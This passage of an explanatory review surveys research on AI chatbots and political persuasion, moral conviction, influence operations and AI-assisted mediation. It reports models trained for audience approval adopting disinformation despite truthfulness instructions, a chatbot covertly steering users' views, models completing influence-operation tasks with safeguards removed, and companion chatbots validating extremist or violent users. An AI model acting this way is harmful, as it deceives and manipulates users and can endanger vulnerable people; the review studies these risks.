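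| Model | Moral appeals: plain instruction | Moral appeals: information instruction | Sources and numbers: plain instruction | Sources and numbers: information instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 4.8 |

When told only to persuade, all four models scored higher on moral appeals than on sources and numbers. A moral rating of 3 is still moderate. It means the chatbot makes one or two brief appeals to values but reasons mostly about practical matters. The information instruction lowered every model's moral rating by 0.6 to 0.9 points but didn't eliminate moral appeals.

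A rating of 3 for morals may not mean the same as a rating of 3 for evidence, so changes in the rating of a single technique are more informative than comparisons between techniques. Both topics also lend themselves to moral argument, and the researchers didn't rate human campaigners for comparison. Even so, the ratings contradict the idea that LLMs naturally argue mainly from statistics.

Moral appeals were associated with slightly more persuasion. Each extra point on the moral scale was associated with 0.04 points more attitude change on a five-point scale, while sources and numbers had no detectable association. These results are weak evidence of what persuades people, because a chatbot adapts to the person it is talking to. For example, urging people to act outside the chat, such as by calling a politician, had the strongest positive association with attitude change. The urging might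 have persuaded them, or the chatbots might have mainly urged people who had already changed their minds.

LLMs also differ in which moral concerns they raise. For *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems*, Kao, Panasyuk and colleagues (2025) used three older models to write 134,136 attacks on press releases from US government agencies and laboratories. In GPT-4's attacks, 32% of the moral words were about care, 26% each about loyalty and authority, and only 12% about fairness. Hendricks and colleagues tested AI arguments that appealed to individual rights and fairness, which a model might not choose by itself. But most of the press releases concerned defense, where words about protection and command are hard to avoid. An attack on a low minimum wage would probably mention fairness more often.

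### Training a model to win an audience

Developers and campaigns can also train models on what succeeds with an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained LLMs to compete for the approval of simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the election setting, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 12.5% more populist rhetoric and 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even though the models were told to stay truthful.

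Populist rhetoric typically sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite, so it appeals to morals more than talk of staff turnover does. But the study used LLMs as voters, and they may reward populism more or less than people do. It also provides no evidence of how a human reader's moral conviction would change.

Training on real people's reactions led to a different result. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to choose what open LLMs would say. The chosen replies contained more checkable claims and were slightly less accurate. The models' different goals may explain part of the difference. Offering new information may work best for changing one person's opinion in conversation, while giving people someone to blame may work better for getting attention. The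 two studies differ in too many other ways to settle this.

### Could AI's arguments lower moral conviction?

If people mostly hear practical arguments from AI, their moral conviction might fall, as it did in the hiring experiments. But they might not become more willing to compromise, since the participants in those experiments didn't.

However, an argument can be factual and moral at once. "A full-time worker on this wage can't afford to heat her home" is a checkable claim about harm. The moral messages in the hiring experiments included a factual example and still raised moral conviction. The number of facts in a conversation is therefore a poor guide to its likely effect. A chatbot that lists 25 facts about hungry children may moralize the issue far more than one with 25 facts about inflation.

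A campaign could instruct a chatbot to provoke moral outrage. In the two experiments by Chen and colleagues, the chatbots almost never refused to persuade people. In the petition study, each set of instructions generally produced the intended reaction, by participants' own reports, and one set called for empathy and outrage. A chatbot given those instructions might well raise moral conviction, particularly among people who already support the cause.

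Campaigns trying to win over opponents have little reason to prefer moral reframing, since it did worse than simply telling the AI to persuade. Campaigns seeking signatures and donations from their own side may find moral outrage more attractive, but in the petition experiment a simple plan for when and how to act worked at least as well.

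## Would such an effect reach many people outside experiments?

In almost all of these persuasion experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a political issue with a chatbot. In ordinary life, people choose their own topics, and they mostly ask chatbots for help with homework, business and writing. A message that hardens views in a survey will have little effect on the public if few people encounter it.

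Moralized messages could reach people by at least four routes:

- A company could change its own chatbot so that it slips arguments into everyday conversations.
- Automated accounts could post the messages on social media.
- Political campaigns could send them to voters.
- A chatbot could reinforce a vulnerable user's grievances over many private conversations.

The strongest evidence concerns companies that change their own chatbots.

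### A chatbot that slips in arguments

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a so-called "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) use the episode in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* to illustrate the common fear that the few companies behind popular chatbots could steer what millions of users believe. They tested what a subtler attempt would achieve.

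The researchers built a chatbot platform with features like those of ChatGPT and Claude, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks. For 1,422 people, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in a conversation. Another 1,106 used an unmodified chatbot. The remaining 632 also used the unmodified chatbot, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

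Velez and colleagues tried to create favorable conditions for covert persuasion. Few Americans have firm opinions on UBI, and it fits easily into conversations about jobs, money or automation. Participants also earned money for holding at least ten conversations a week. Even so, after five weeks only a third of the covert group had come across any mention of UBI. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested economic topics to everyone's home screen, which helped raise the share to 60% by the end.

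The results, each compared with people who had heard no argument about UBI, were as follows:

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes toward the side argued | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in support for a UBI of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Increase in seeing the chatbot as biased | 0.12 SD | 1.28 SD |

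The covert effect is barely statistically significant, with a margin of error from about zero to 0.069 SD. Velez and colleagues compare it to the small effect of campaign advertisements on how voters feel about a candidate. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect built up over time.

Low exposure explains only part of the gap between the covert and overt effects. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of hearing the assigned argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those who heard it was about 0.034 / 0.51, or 0.07 SD. That is still only a fifth of the overt conversation's effect. One likely reason is that when the covert chatbot mentioned UBI, it typically used 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard the argument 2.4 times as often as those with the fewest, but they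 were no more persuaded.

The comparison also favors the overt conversation because people answered the questions straight after it, while a covert mention could be weeks old. If the overt effect on UBI faded as quickly as the effect of the GPT-4o conversations studied by Hackenburg and colleagues, it would fall to about 0.13 SD within a month, nearly four times the covert effect rather than ten times. We can't check this, because Velez and colleagues canceled a planned follow-up survey when the covert effect proved so small.

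Users in the covert group were also more likely than the control group to feel that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though these differences were only 0.11 to 0.13 SD. They sent about as many messages as the control group, but the researchers were paying them to keep talking, so we don't know whether ordinary customers would have left.

### Would a determined company do better?

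Velez and colleagues list reasons why the effect could be smaller or larger outside their experiment. Attitudes to UBI should be easy to change, so they expect smaller effects on a polarized issue or in a prominent election. The payments and suggested topics also probably created more opportunities for persuasion than ordinary use would. On the other hand, they deliberately kept the chatbot restrained and changed only its instructions, whereas a company could train a model to be more persuasive or have it draw on biased sources. Participants had also used the chatbot for only four weeks before the covert persuasion began, and they knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information.

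A company could also push users to the left or right on many issues at once. This would give it far more opportunities to influence them than pushing a single policy would, but also give outside auditors more chances to catch it.

For sacred values, a bigger limitation is that the chatbot never covertly reinforced what people already believed. In the covert group, it argued against the existing view of 1,323 people, and the other 99 had been neutral. Reinforcing an existing view is probably the easier way to make a preference absolute, and users may also be slower to object to a chatbot that takes their side. In the experiments on sycophancy, people considered the flattering chatbots unbiased.

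Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary, mildly flattering chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, which is somewhat reassuring. But nobody had told that chatbot to promote a cause. Neither experiment tested a covert chatbot that told supporters of a $20 minimum wage, week after week, that anything less was an insult to workers. The UBI survey also measured only agreement, not whether supporters would settle for a smaller payment.

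### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

The most complete public figures on political use come from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week in late September. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) added figures for Election Day, and *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, by the research group Free Systems, used the company's data from the spring.

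| Period (2026) | Type of conversation | Share of US conversations with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | Mainly about politics and public records | About 0.5% |
| Late September | Touching on politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Late September | About elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Late September | Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| Election Day | Touching on politics | About 10% |
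| Election Day | About elections or voting | More than 5% |

The share of conversations about elections was about ten times as high on Election Day as in September. The pattern was similar but much weaker in the spring, when the share of political conversations rose from about 0.4% to 0.5% in eight states that held primaries in May and barely changed in states that voted later. Anyone who wanted to influence voters through a chatbot would have most of their opportunities in the few days around an election.

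Most people were looking for facts, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. In the spring, only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. But people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide on judicial races and ballot measures. These voters may be easy to influence because they have no firm view, but they are unlikely to form a sacred value by asking a chatbot about two candidates for county judge.

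These figures are shares of conversations, so they can make political use look rarer than it is. At the September rates, a person who has ten conversations a week would have two or three a year about elections and about 30 that touch on politics in the broad sense. Claude's users may also differ from those of other chatbots.

Contentious moral issues come up even less often. On the platform built by Velez and colleagues, abortion appeared in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss abortion about once every five years.

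Some people discuss politics with chatbots far more than average. Velez and colleagues point out that these are probably the most politically engaged users, whose attitudes tend to be hardest to change. They are therefore hard to convert, but they could still become more absolute about what they already believe. A campaigner who argues about the minimum wage with a chatbot every evening would hear far more on the subject than anyone in the field experiment did.

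### Small shifts and a distant threshold

A small average shift could still matter if it pushed some people past the point where they refuse all trades. Take the earlier bell curve of commitment to an issue, but suppose that only people more than two SDs above the mean hold it sacred. If a message moves everyone up by *d* SDs, the share above the threshold becomes

share = 1 − Φ(2 − *d*)

where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of people less than *x* SDs above the mean of a bell curve. The two effects from the field experiment then give these results:

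| Shift | Share with a sacred value | Extra people per million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 0 |
| 0.034 SD | 2.5% | About 1,900 |
| 0.36 SD | 5% | About 27,800 |

On these numbers, covert persuasion would hardly change how a legislature bargains. If everyone had an openly persuasive conversation with an AI, the number of absolutists would more than double, but no company or campaign can make everyone have one.

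The calculation assumes that everyone moves by the same amount and that sacredness moves as policy attitudes do. Nobody has shown either. Suppose instead that the covert messages moved 1% of people by 3.4 SD and had no effect on anyone else. The average shift would still be 0.034 SD, but the share above the threshold would rise to about 3.2%, or 9,000 extra people per million. A shift that large is hard to imagine after a few sentences about UBI, but less so after an AI has talked for months with someone who was already in trouble.

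The other assumption could be wrong in the opposite direction. The practical arguments about hiring software changed people's opinions but lowered their moral conviction, so a chatbot could persuade many people to support a policy and leave fewer of them treating it as a matter of principle.

### Automated accounts

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn about groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep consistent identities, work toward a shared goal and adapt to people's reactions with little human oversight. Older bots mostly repeated the same content on a schedule, which made them easier to detect. A swarm could vary its language, join different communities and stay in them for months.

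Such accounts could make it look as though other people hold the same value, which a written argument can't do. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people update their opinions more on what their peers seem to think than on evidence, so many apparently independent accounts could create a false consensus. If a voter drifted back from $20 to $17, fake accounts posing as neighbors might even express outrage.

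Judging by the Barcelona and Palestinian experiments on community opinion, a swarm might do more to change how willing people are to fight for a position than to make them start refusing to trade it away.

Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as possibilities. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, similarly calls swarms a plausible near-future development. The best-studied precedent is the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, which relied on people. It was large, but 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

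Recent operations that used AI also seem to have reached few people. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a network that used ChatGPT to promote a supposed think tank with copied research and a "sovereignty index" favorable to Russia. Its typical posts got few views, although its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two operations that likely originated in China, one blaming data centers for rising electricity bills and the other attacking US tariffs. OpenAI found no evidence that the data center operation had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts.

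Finding an audience may be harder than writing the posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the likely main drivers of engagement included the popularity of the accounts that posted the material, and that the use of AI-generated content did not seem decisive. An LLM can write a thousand moral arguments in minutes, but it can't build a large following of real people as quickly.

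This record is incomplete because companies can report only the operations they catch, and a successful swarm would go unnoticed. Views are also an unreliable measure of reach. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that Russian operators used bots to inflate the view counts of fabricated posts before the midterms. Even accurate view counts would not show whether viewers became less willing to compromise.

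Models also cannot yet run influence operations entirely on their own. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a test of whether its models could plan and run one without human prompting. With safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, two models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half of the tasks, though Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction.

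Material from fake accounts can also reach people through ordinary chatbots. In October 2026, a Russia-linked video falsely accused a US Senate candidate in Texas of misconduct, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Schroeder and colleagues describe a slower method, in which a pro-Kremlin network has copied articles across hundreds of rarely visited websites, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data. A user who would ignore an anonymous account might believe the same claim from a familiar assistant.

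### Campaign messages

Campaigns can put a short moral argument in an email, a leaflet or an advertisement without waiting for voters to raise the issue. The study by Hendricks and colleagues is most relevant to this route, because its participants read short texts and didn't have to hold a conversation. But researchers gave those participants the texts to read, while voters can delete an email without opening it.

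Campaigns that use chatbots face an additional obstacle. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to imagine that a campaign wanted to talk to them about an issue they cared about. Participants were randomly told that they would talk to a human or a chatbot, and that the aim was to inform or to persuade them. In both countries, people considered outreach by AI less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy than outreach by humans, and they thought less of the organization behind it. They reacted similarly to outreach that openly aimed to persuade.

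Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that such reactions may limit how many people AI persuasion can reach. Their own results are less clear on this point, because AI outreach did worse in both countries on five of the six outcomes, but the exception was people's willingness to take part in the conversation. The researchers also told participants plainly when the campaigner was a machine. A campaign worker who has an LLM draft a leaflet and sends it out under the candidate's name may face no penalty, because readers can't tell that AI wrote it.

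Disapproval might also matter less among a campaign's own supporters, who already trust the sender. They are the people most likely to open its emails and most likely to start treating a political preference as sacred. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch didn't test messages from a campaign to its own supporters.

### Long conversations with vulnerable users

The studies of vulnerable users concern a much smaller group and a more serious harm. Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026), in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, tested ten chatbots for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism. Analysts posed as users who were curious about antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants, who already held such views, or who wanted to act on them. They rated about 1,800 replies from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk).

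The results varied widely between chatbots. Arya, a chatbot from the fringe social network Gab, gave high-risk replies 162 times out of 180. Among the nine mainstream systems, about one reply in 30 was high risk, and more than half of replies challenged or redirected the user. The companion apps, which offer simulated friendship or romance, did worse than general-purpose chatbots. Two of them, Nomi and Replika, uncritically validated what the user said in 49% and 43% of replies, compared with 3% to 7% for ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok.

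The average risk score of the mainstream systems rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end, which Dukić and colleagues see as a sign that safeguards may weaken over time. The procedure could account for some of the rise, because analysts began each conversation with standard prompts and then pressed harder wherever a reply seemed weak. But a real user with a grievance might also press harder at those points.

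High-risk replies more often reinforced a harmful story, especially a conspiracy theory, than called for violence. This matters for sacralization because belief in a hostile enemy can create the sense of threat that seemed to play a role among young Palestinians. But the study rated what chatbots wrote, and no vulnerable person took part, so it can't show that anyone's views hardened, let alone that anyone began to treat a political demand as non-negotiable.

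A framework by Obaidi and colleagues (2026) describes how such a process might unfold. According to the University of Copenhagen's summary, *Artificial intelligence may accelerate the path to radicalisation* (2026), people first come across extreme content, often without looking for it, and repetition then reinforces it. They then form bonds with a group, which may include AI-generated "peers", and in rare cases turn to violence. Those most at risk are already isolated, marginalized or unsure of their identity, or have a strong need for order and belonging. Obaidi stresses that AI amplifies these processes and does not create radicalization "out of the blue".

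The framework is a theory that combines earlier research, so it provides no estimate of how many people go through these phases or how much AI speeds them up. It fits the Barcelona experiment in which two minutes of exclusion made men more willing to fight for values they had not held sacred. Lonely users may already feel excluded when they start talking to a chatbot, after years of rejection by real people.

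Dukić and colleagues also recount a case that comes close to moralization outside a laboratory. Before the 2021 attack at Windsor Castle, the perpetrator had formed a long relationship with an AI "girlfriend" on Replika. Over many affirming conversations, he came to see killing Queen Elizabeth II as a moral act, although the chatbot never explicitly advocated terrorism. He was also delusional and believed the chatbot was an angel. A single case can't establish what he would have done without the chatbot. Dukić and colleagues acknowledge that little data exists on whether conversations about extremism lead to real-world action.

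The field experiment was too small to rule out such cases. If covert persuasion made one user in 10,000 dangerous, a group of 1,422 people would most likely include no such user, but 100 million users would include about 10,000 of them.

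## Could AI make political positions easier to negotiate instead?

An LLM that can argue for one side can also argue for the other, urge moderation or draft a compromise. In several experiments, short exchanges of this kind made political opponents less hostile or brought their opinions closer together. Most of the reduction in hostility faded within weeks. Nobody appears to have tested whether AI can make a person who refuses every trade willing to accept one.

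### Allies who disagree and opponents who agree

People generally expect members of their own party to agree with them and members of the other party to disagree. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot breaks that expectation. In September 2025, 1,983 US Democrats and Republicans each chose an issue that mattered to them and wrote down their position. They then had up to four exchanges with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The chatbot spoke as a member of their own party or the other party, and either agreed or disagreed with them, in all four combinations.

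Before the conversations, participants rated their own party 47.5 points warmer than the other party, on scales from 0 to 100. Afterward, the researchers compared each group's gap with that of people who had talked to an agreeing member of their own party. The gap was 5.3 points smaller among people who had talked to an agreeing opponent, mainly because they felt 4.3 points warmer toward the other party. It was 3.1 points smaller among people who had talked to a disagreeing ally, but mainly because they felt 2.3 points cooler toward their own party. Talking to a disagreeing opponent also seemed to reduce the gap, by 3.0 points, but this effect disappeared when the analysis included only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance.

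These numbers are harder to interpret because the baseline is a conversation with an ally who agrees. If that conversation makes people fonder of their own party, part of each difference comes from it and not from the conversation that broke expectations.

Participants' own positions didn't change detectably, and neither did their support for violence against the other party. Most people rated their support for violence below 20 out of 100, so it had little room to fall. When 1,627 participants answered a second survey at least four weeks later, the differences in warmth had disappeared. The only clear effect left was that people who had met a disagreeing ally still placed their own party about 4 points further from their own view than the baseline group did.

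That leftover effect may be more relevant to sacred values than the warmth is. A campaigner who learns that many fellow campaigners would accept $17 an hour may worry less about their outrage if she accepts it too. Or she might conclude that she is the cause's last honest defender and refuse to compromise. Kim and colleagues didn't measure anything that would tell us which reaction is more common.

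People also disliked conversations that broke their expectations. They found them less satisfying than conversations with an agreeing ally, were less willing to have similar ones and trusted AI less afterward. A company that wants its customers to return has little commercial reason to offer such conversations.

### Meeting the other party through a chatbot

A chatbot can also just describe what a typical opponent thinks. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of this approach with 3,960 US partisans. In one, Democrats greatly underestimated how much Republicans cared about buying environmentally friendly products. A ten-minute conversation with a chatbot speaking as a Republican made their estimates more accurate, even though the chatbot was less favorable to such products than real Republicans were.

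The most useful result comes from a choice that 1,069 people made after five minutes with a chatbot. They could talk to a real member of the other party or contemplate their own death, and they then had to spend three minutes doing what they chose. Of those who had discussed immigration with a chatbot from the other party, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of those who had discussed cats and dogs. Negotiation requires talking to opponents, so this is a small step toward it.

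The warmth faded quickly here too. In the last study, Democrats who had talked to a Republican chatbot felt 0.46 SD warmer toward Republicans than a control group did. A week later the difference was 0.05 SD, which could easily be chance.

### Debate or discussion

*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people harden their positions when they argue with a machine that is trying to beat them. The study included 527 Americans, 469 of whom talked to a chatbot built on GPT-5.1. Some argued for their own view on an issue such as voting by mail, and others had to argue against their own view. The chatbot always took the side opposite the one the participant was arguing. In the debate version it tried to win, and in the discussion version it looked for common ground without necessarily compromising.

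For people who argued their own view, the format made no detectable difference. The gap between how they rated people who agreed with them and people who disagreed shrank by 0.34 SD after a debate and 0.27 SD after a discussion. For people who argued against their own view, discussion reduced this gap by 0.26 SD more than debate did. Their understanding of the other side and support for democratic norms were also higher after a discussion than after a debate.

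The likely reason is that people who played devil's advocate heard the chatbot defend what they really believed. Participants who instead wrote an essay against their own view, without AI, reported understanding the other side 0.53 SD better than the devil's advocates did. An exercise meant to open people's minds may work less well if an eloquent chatbot keeps arguing for their original opinion.

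Only 58 people wrote essays, so comparisons with that group are imprecise. Among people who argued their own view, those who talked to the chatbot became 0.33 SD less hostile than the essay writers, a difference just short of statistical significance. Their support for democratic norms also fell by 0.35 SD relative to the essay writers', although 44% of participants had started with the highest possible score, so their scores couldn't rise. Two weeks later, the reduction in hostility had not carried over to a new issue. The study didn't measure whether people were still less hostile toward opponents on the original issue.

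Other experiments have used AI to make people's opinions more moderate. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, found that chatbots that argued against people's most polarized views made those views less extreme, in two experiments with 1,035 participants. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, reports effects that lasted a month. In Walter's first experiment, a chatbot persuaded Americans to adopt more moderate views on US support for Ukraine. In the second, chatbots reduced polarization about as well as paid human persuaders or a fixed text did.

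A position can become more moderate without becoming more negotiable. A chatbot might persuade someone to lower their wage demand from $20 to $18 an hour, but that person may then treat $18 as sacred. If employers would pay at most $17, the two sides are closer but still can't make a deal.

### Does AI move opinions as public deliberation does?

In a deliberative poll, a representative group of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses policies in small groups and questions experts with competing views. Researchers survey the citizens before and after. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, used four such US polls as a standard for judging how AI influences people. They asked 4,088 Americans for their views on proposals from the polls, 65 in all, on subjects such as taxes, benefits, voting and energy. Most participants then discussed the proposals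 with one of six LLMs, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, while a control group talked to an LLM about travel.

The conversations tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the polls had. The control group showed no such pattern, so discussing the issues seems to have caused it. This is good news about the direction of AI's influence, at least when nobody instructs the model to persuade.

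The polls had also brought people closer together, but the AI conversations did not. On a 0-to-10 scale, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but was essentially unchanged after the conversations (+0.03). The overall spread of opinions fell by 0.13 points in the polls and rose by about 0.1 points after the conversations. That rise was statistically significant, but it was not significantly different from the change in the control group, so it is weak evidence that AI drives people apart.

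Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible explanation, since a fellow citizen with opposing views is less likely than a chatbot to flatter people. They didn't test this, and the ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's study narrowed disagreements even though it flattered people. The simplest difference is that participants in a deliberative poll meet people who disagree with them, unlike someone alone with a chatbot.

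Even real deliberative polls may do little to reduce disagreement over sacred values. Hewitt and colleagues note that the polls reduce disagreement on complex policy questions, rather than on symbolic issues tied to people's identity. For example, a technical question about tax credits is easier to deliberate about than sovereignty over a holy city.

### More respect without agreement, and the reverse

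An earlier experiment tried to make political conversations more respectful without changing people's opinions. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), 1,574 Americans talked online in October 2022, each with someone who disagreed with them about gun laws. In some pairs, OpenAI's GPT-3 suggested ways for one person to reword messages before sending them. The suggestions restated the other person's point, acknowledged that the other view was legitimate or made the message more polite. People accepted about two-thirds of them.

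The suggestions mostly benefited the conversation partners of the people who received them. Partners of people who received at least one suggestion rated the conversation 4 percentage points better than the control group did, and scored 2.5 points higher on respect for opponents in general. In conversations long enough for all four planned suggestions, the gain in respect was about 6 points. The suggestions had no detectable effect on anyone's views about gun laws. When the researchers contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no lasting effects.

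Two experiments in 2024 had almost the opposite result. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 argue against people's views on immigration (1,862 participants) or on the role of teachers' political views in schools (1,819). Most versions of the AI's arguments moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Respect for opponents rose significantly only when people had a back-and-forth conversation about schools, and in many of those conversations the AI was arguing for tolerance.

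AI can therefore produce either respect or agreement without the other, and neither guarantees that people will be willing to make a deal. For example, a gun owner could wholeheartedly agree with the 2023 survey statement "I respect the opinions of people who disagree with me on gun regulation" and still reject every new restriction.

### Statements that both sides can endorse

Some systems go beyond improving the conversation and write something for both sides to approve. The best known is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2024 and named after a philosopher who studied how people reach agreement through discussion. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

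1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One LLM drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second LLM predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the winners.
5. Members vote and write criticisms, and the system uses these to produce a revised statement.

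The experiments involved 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterward. Tessler and colleagues report that the original team replicated the main findings in a representative UK sample. Revised statements tended to give minority views more weight than their share of the group.

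A system that added up how strongly people felt would reward anyone who exaggerated, including a negotiator who faked an absolute refusal. Using rankings removes that advantage, but it also means that a real absolute refusal counts the same as a mild dislike. If four people rank a statement supporting an $18 wage first and the fifth considers a $20 wage sacred, the statement can win without the fifth person having accepted anything. Nobody in these experiments had to give anything up because of a statement they endorsed.

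Critics doubt that agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, which deliberation is supposed to protect. There is also a practical obstacle, since people in a separate study described in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* were less willing to take part in deliberation when AI ran it, especially if they were already skeptical of AI.

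### Joint demands during a war

The closest real case comes from the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, the subject of much of the research on sacred values. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used an AI-assisted process to write joint statements between April and July 2024. Participants wrote statements and voted on one another's. An algorithm selected those with support on every side, and LLMs from the GPT-4 family condensed them. People from each side reviewed the results before a final vote.

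One way the process scored a statement *s* was by its support in the least favorable group:

score(*s*) = min over groups *G* of *a*(*s*, *G*)

where *a*(*s*, *G*) is the share of group *G* that agrees. Suppose 95% of employers and 10% of wage campaigners would accept a $16 minimum wage, while 70% of each would support publishing better data on pay. The first proposal scores 10% and the second 70%. The method is good at finding common ground, but it passes over any issue that one side refuses to trade.

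Each of the joint demands to world leaders won at least 90% support in every group. They included an immediate ceasefire, the release of all hostages and "the recognition of both sides' trauma". The last demand was for others to recognize suffering. It resembles a symbolic concession, but neither side gave up a sacred claim such as the right of return.

Participants had also set red lines, acts or statements that could end the dialogue. One for Israeli Jews was any justification of the October 7 attack. Some people reviewing the results worried that this would forbid any discussion of why the attack happened. The reviewers, not an LLM, resolved this by agreeing that explaining the attack's causes was acceptable but calling it morally right was not. This let them keep the absolute rule and still talk.

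Konya and colleagues call the project a case study, not research. It had no comparison group, and everyone who took part already worked for peace.

### AI as a go-between

People sometimes miss a good deal because each side hides what it would accept. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) tested an LLM as a trusted intermediary among 344 people bargaining over the fictional sale of a web domain. In most pairs, both sides accepted its proposal, and people who had its help were more satisfied with the agreement and thought it was fairer. In the minimum wage dispute, campaigners might privately tell such an intermediary that they would settle for $16, and employers that they would pay up to $18. It could then propose a wage between the two without revealing either figure to the other side.

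AI can also calm people down. Hale and Gratch (2026) found in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* that AI mediators reduced negative emotion more than novice human mediators did. The AI mediators may also have helped people find more mutual gains, but this result was only marginally significant. They sent significantly more messages suggesting trade-offs.

Suggesting more trade-offs helps in an ordinary dispute but could make a dispute over a sacred value worse, because offers of money can backfire. A good AI mediator would have to recognize which demands are negotiable before proposing a trade. Private conversations might help it distinguish sacred values from bluffs, since a negotiator could admit to the AI that a public "never" wasn't sincere.

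*Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* (2026) tried to make LLM-written compromises more acceptable by having each one match both sides about equally closely in emotional terms. Human raters strongly preferred the balanced versions. But rating a compromise as acceptable is easier than living with it, particularly for people who have spent years demanding something else.

### Less hostility is not readiness to trade

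These studies measured many things that could help a negotiation, but not whether anyone gave up an absolute refusal:

| Study | Main outcomes | Closest measure to bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Warmth toward each party, own position, support for violence | Willingness to discuss politics again |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Warmth toward opponents, accuracy about their views | Choosing to talk to a real opponent |
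| Zhu and colleagues | Feelings toward opponents, own position, democratic norms | Tolerance of opponents |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Own position | None |
| Argyle and colleagues, 2023 | Quality of conversation, own position | Respect for opponents |
| Argyle and colleagues, 2025 | Own position, respect for opponents | Support for a candidate with the opposing view |
| Habermas Machine | Preferred statements, division within groups | Endorsing a shared statement |
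| Konya and colleagues | Agreement with joint statements | Endorsing joint demands |
| Hale and Gratch | Negative emotion | Mutual gains in a dispute |
| *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* | Satisfaction, perceived fairness | Accepting a deal over a sale |

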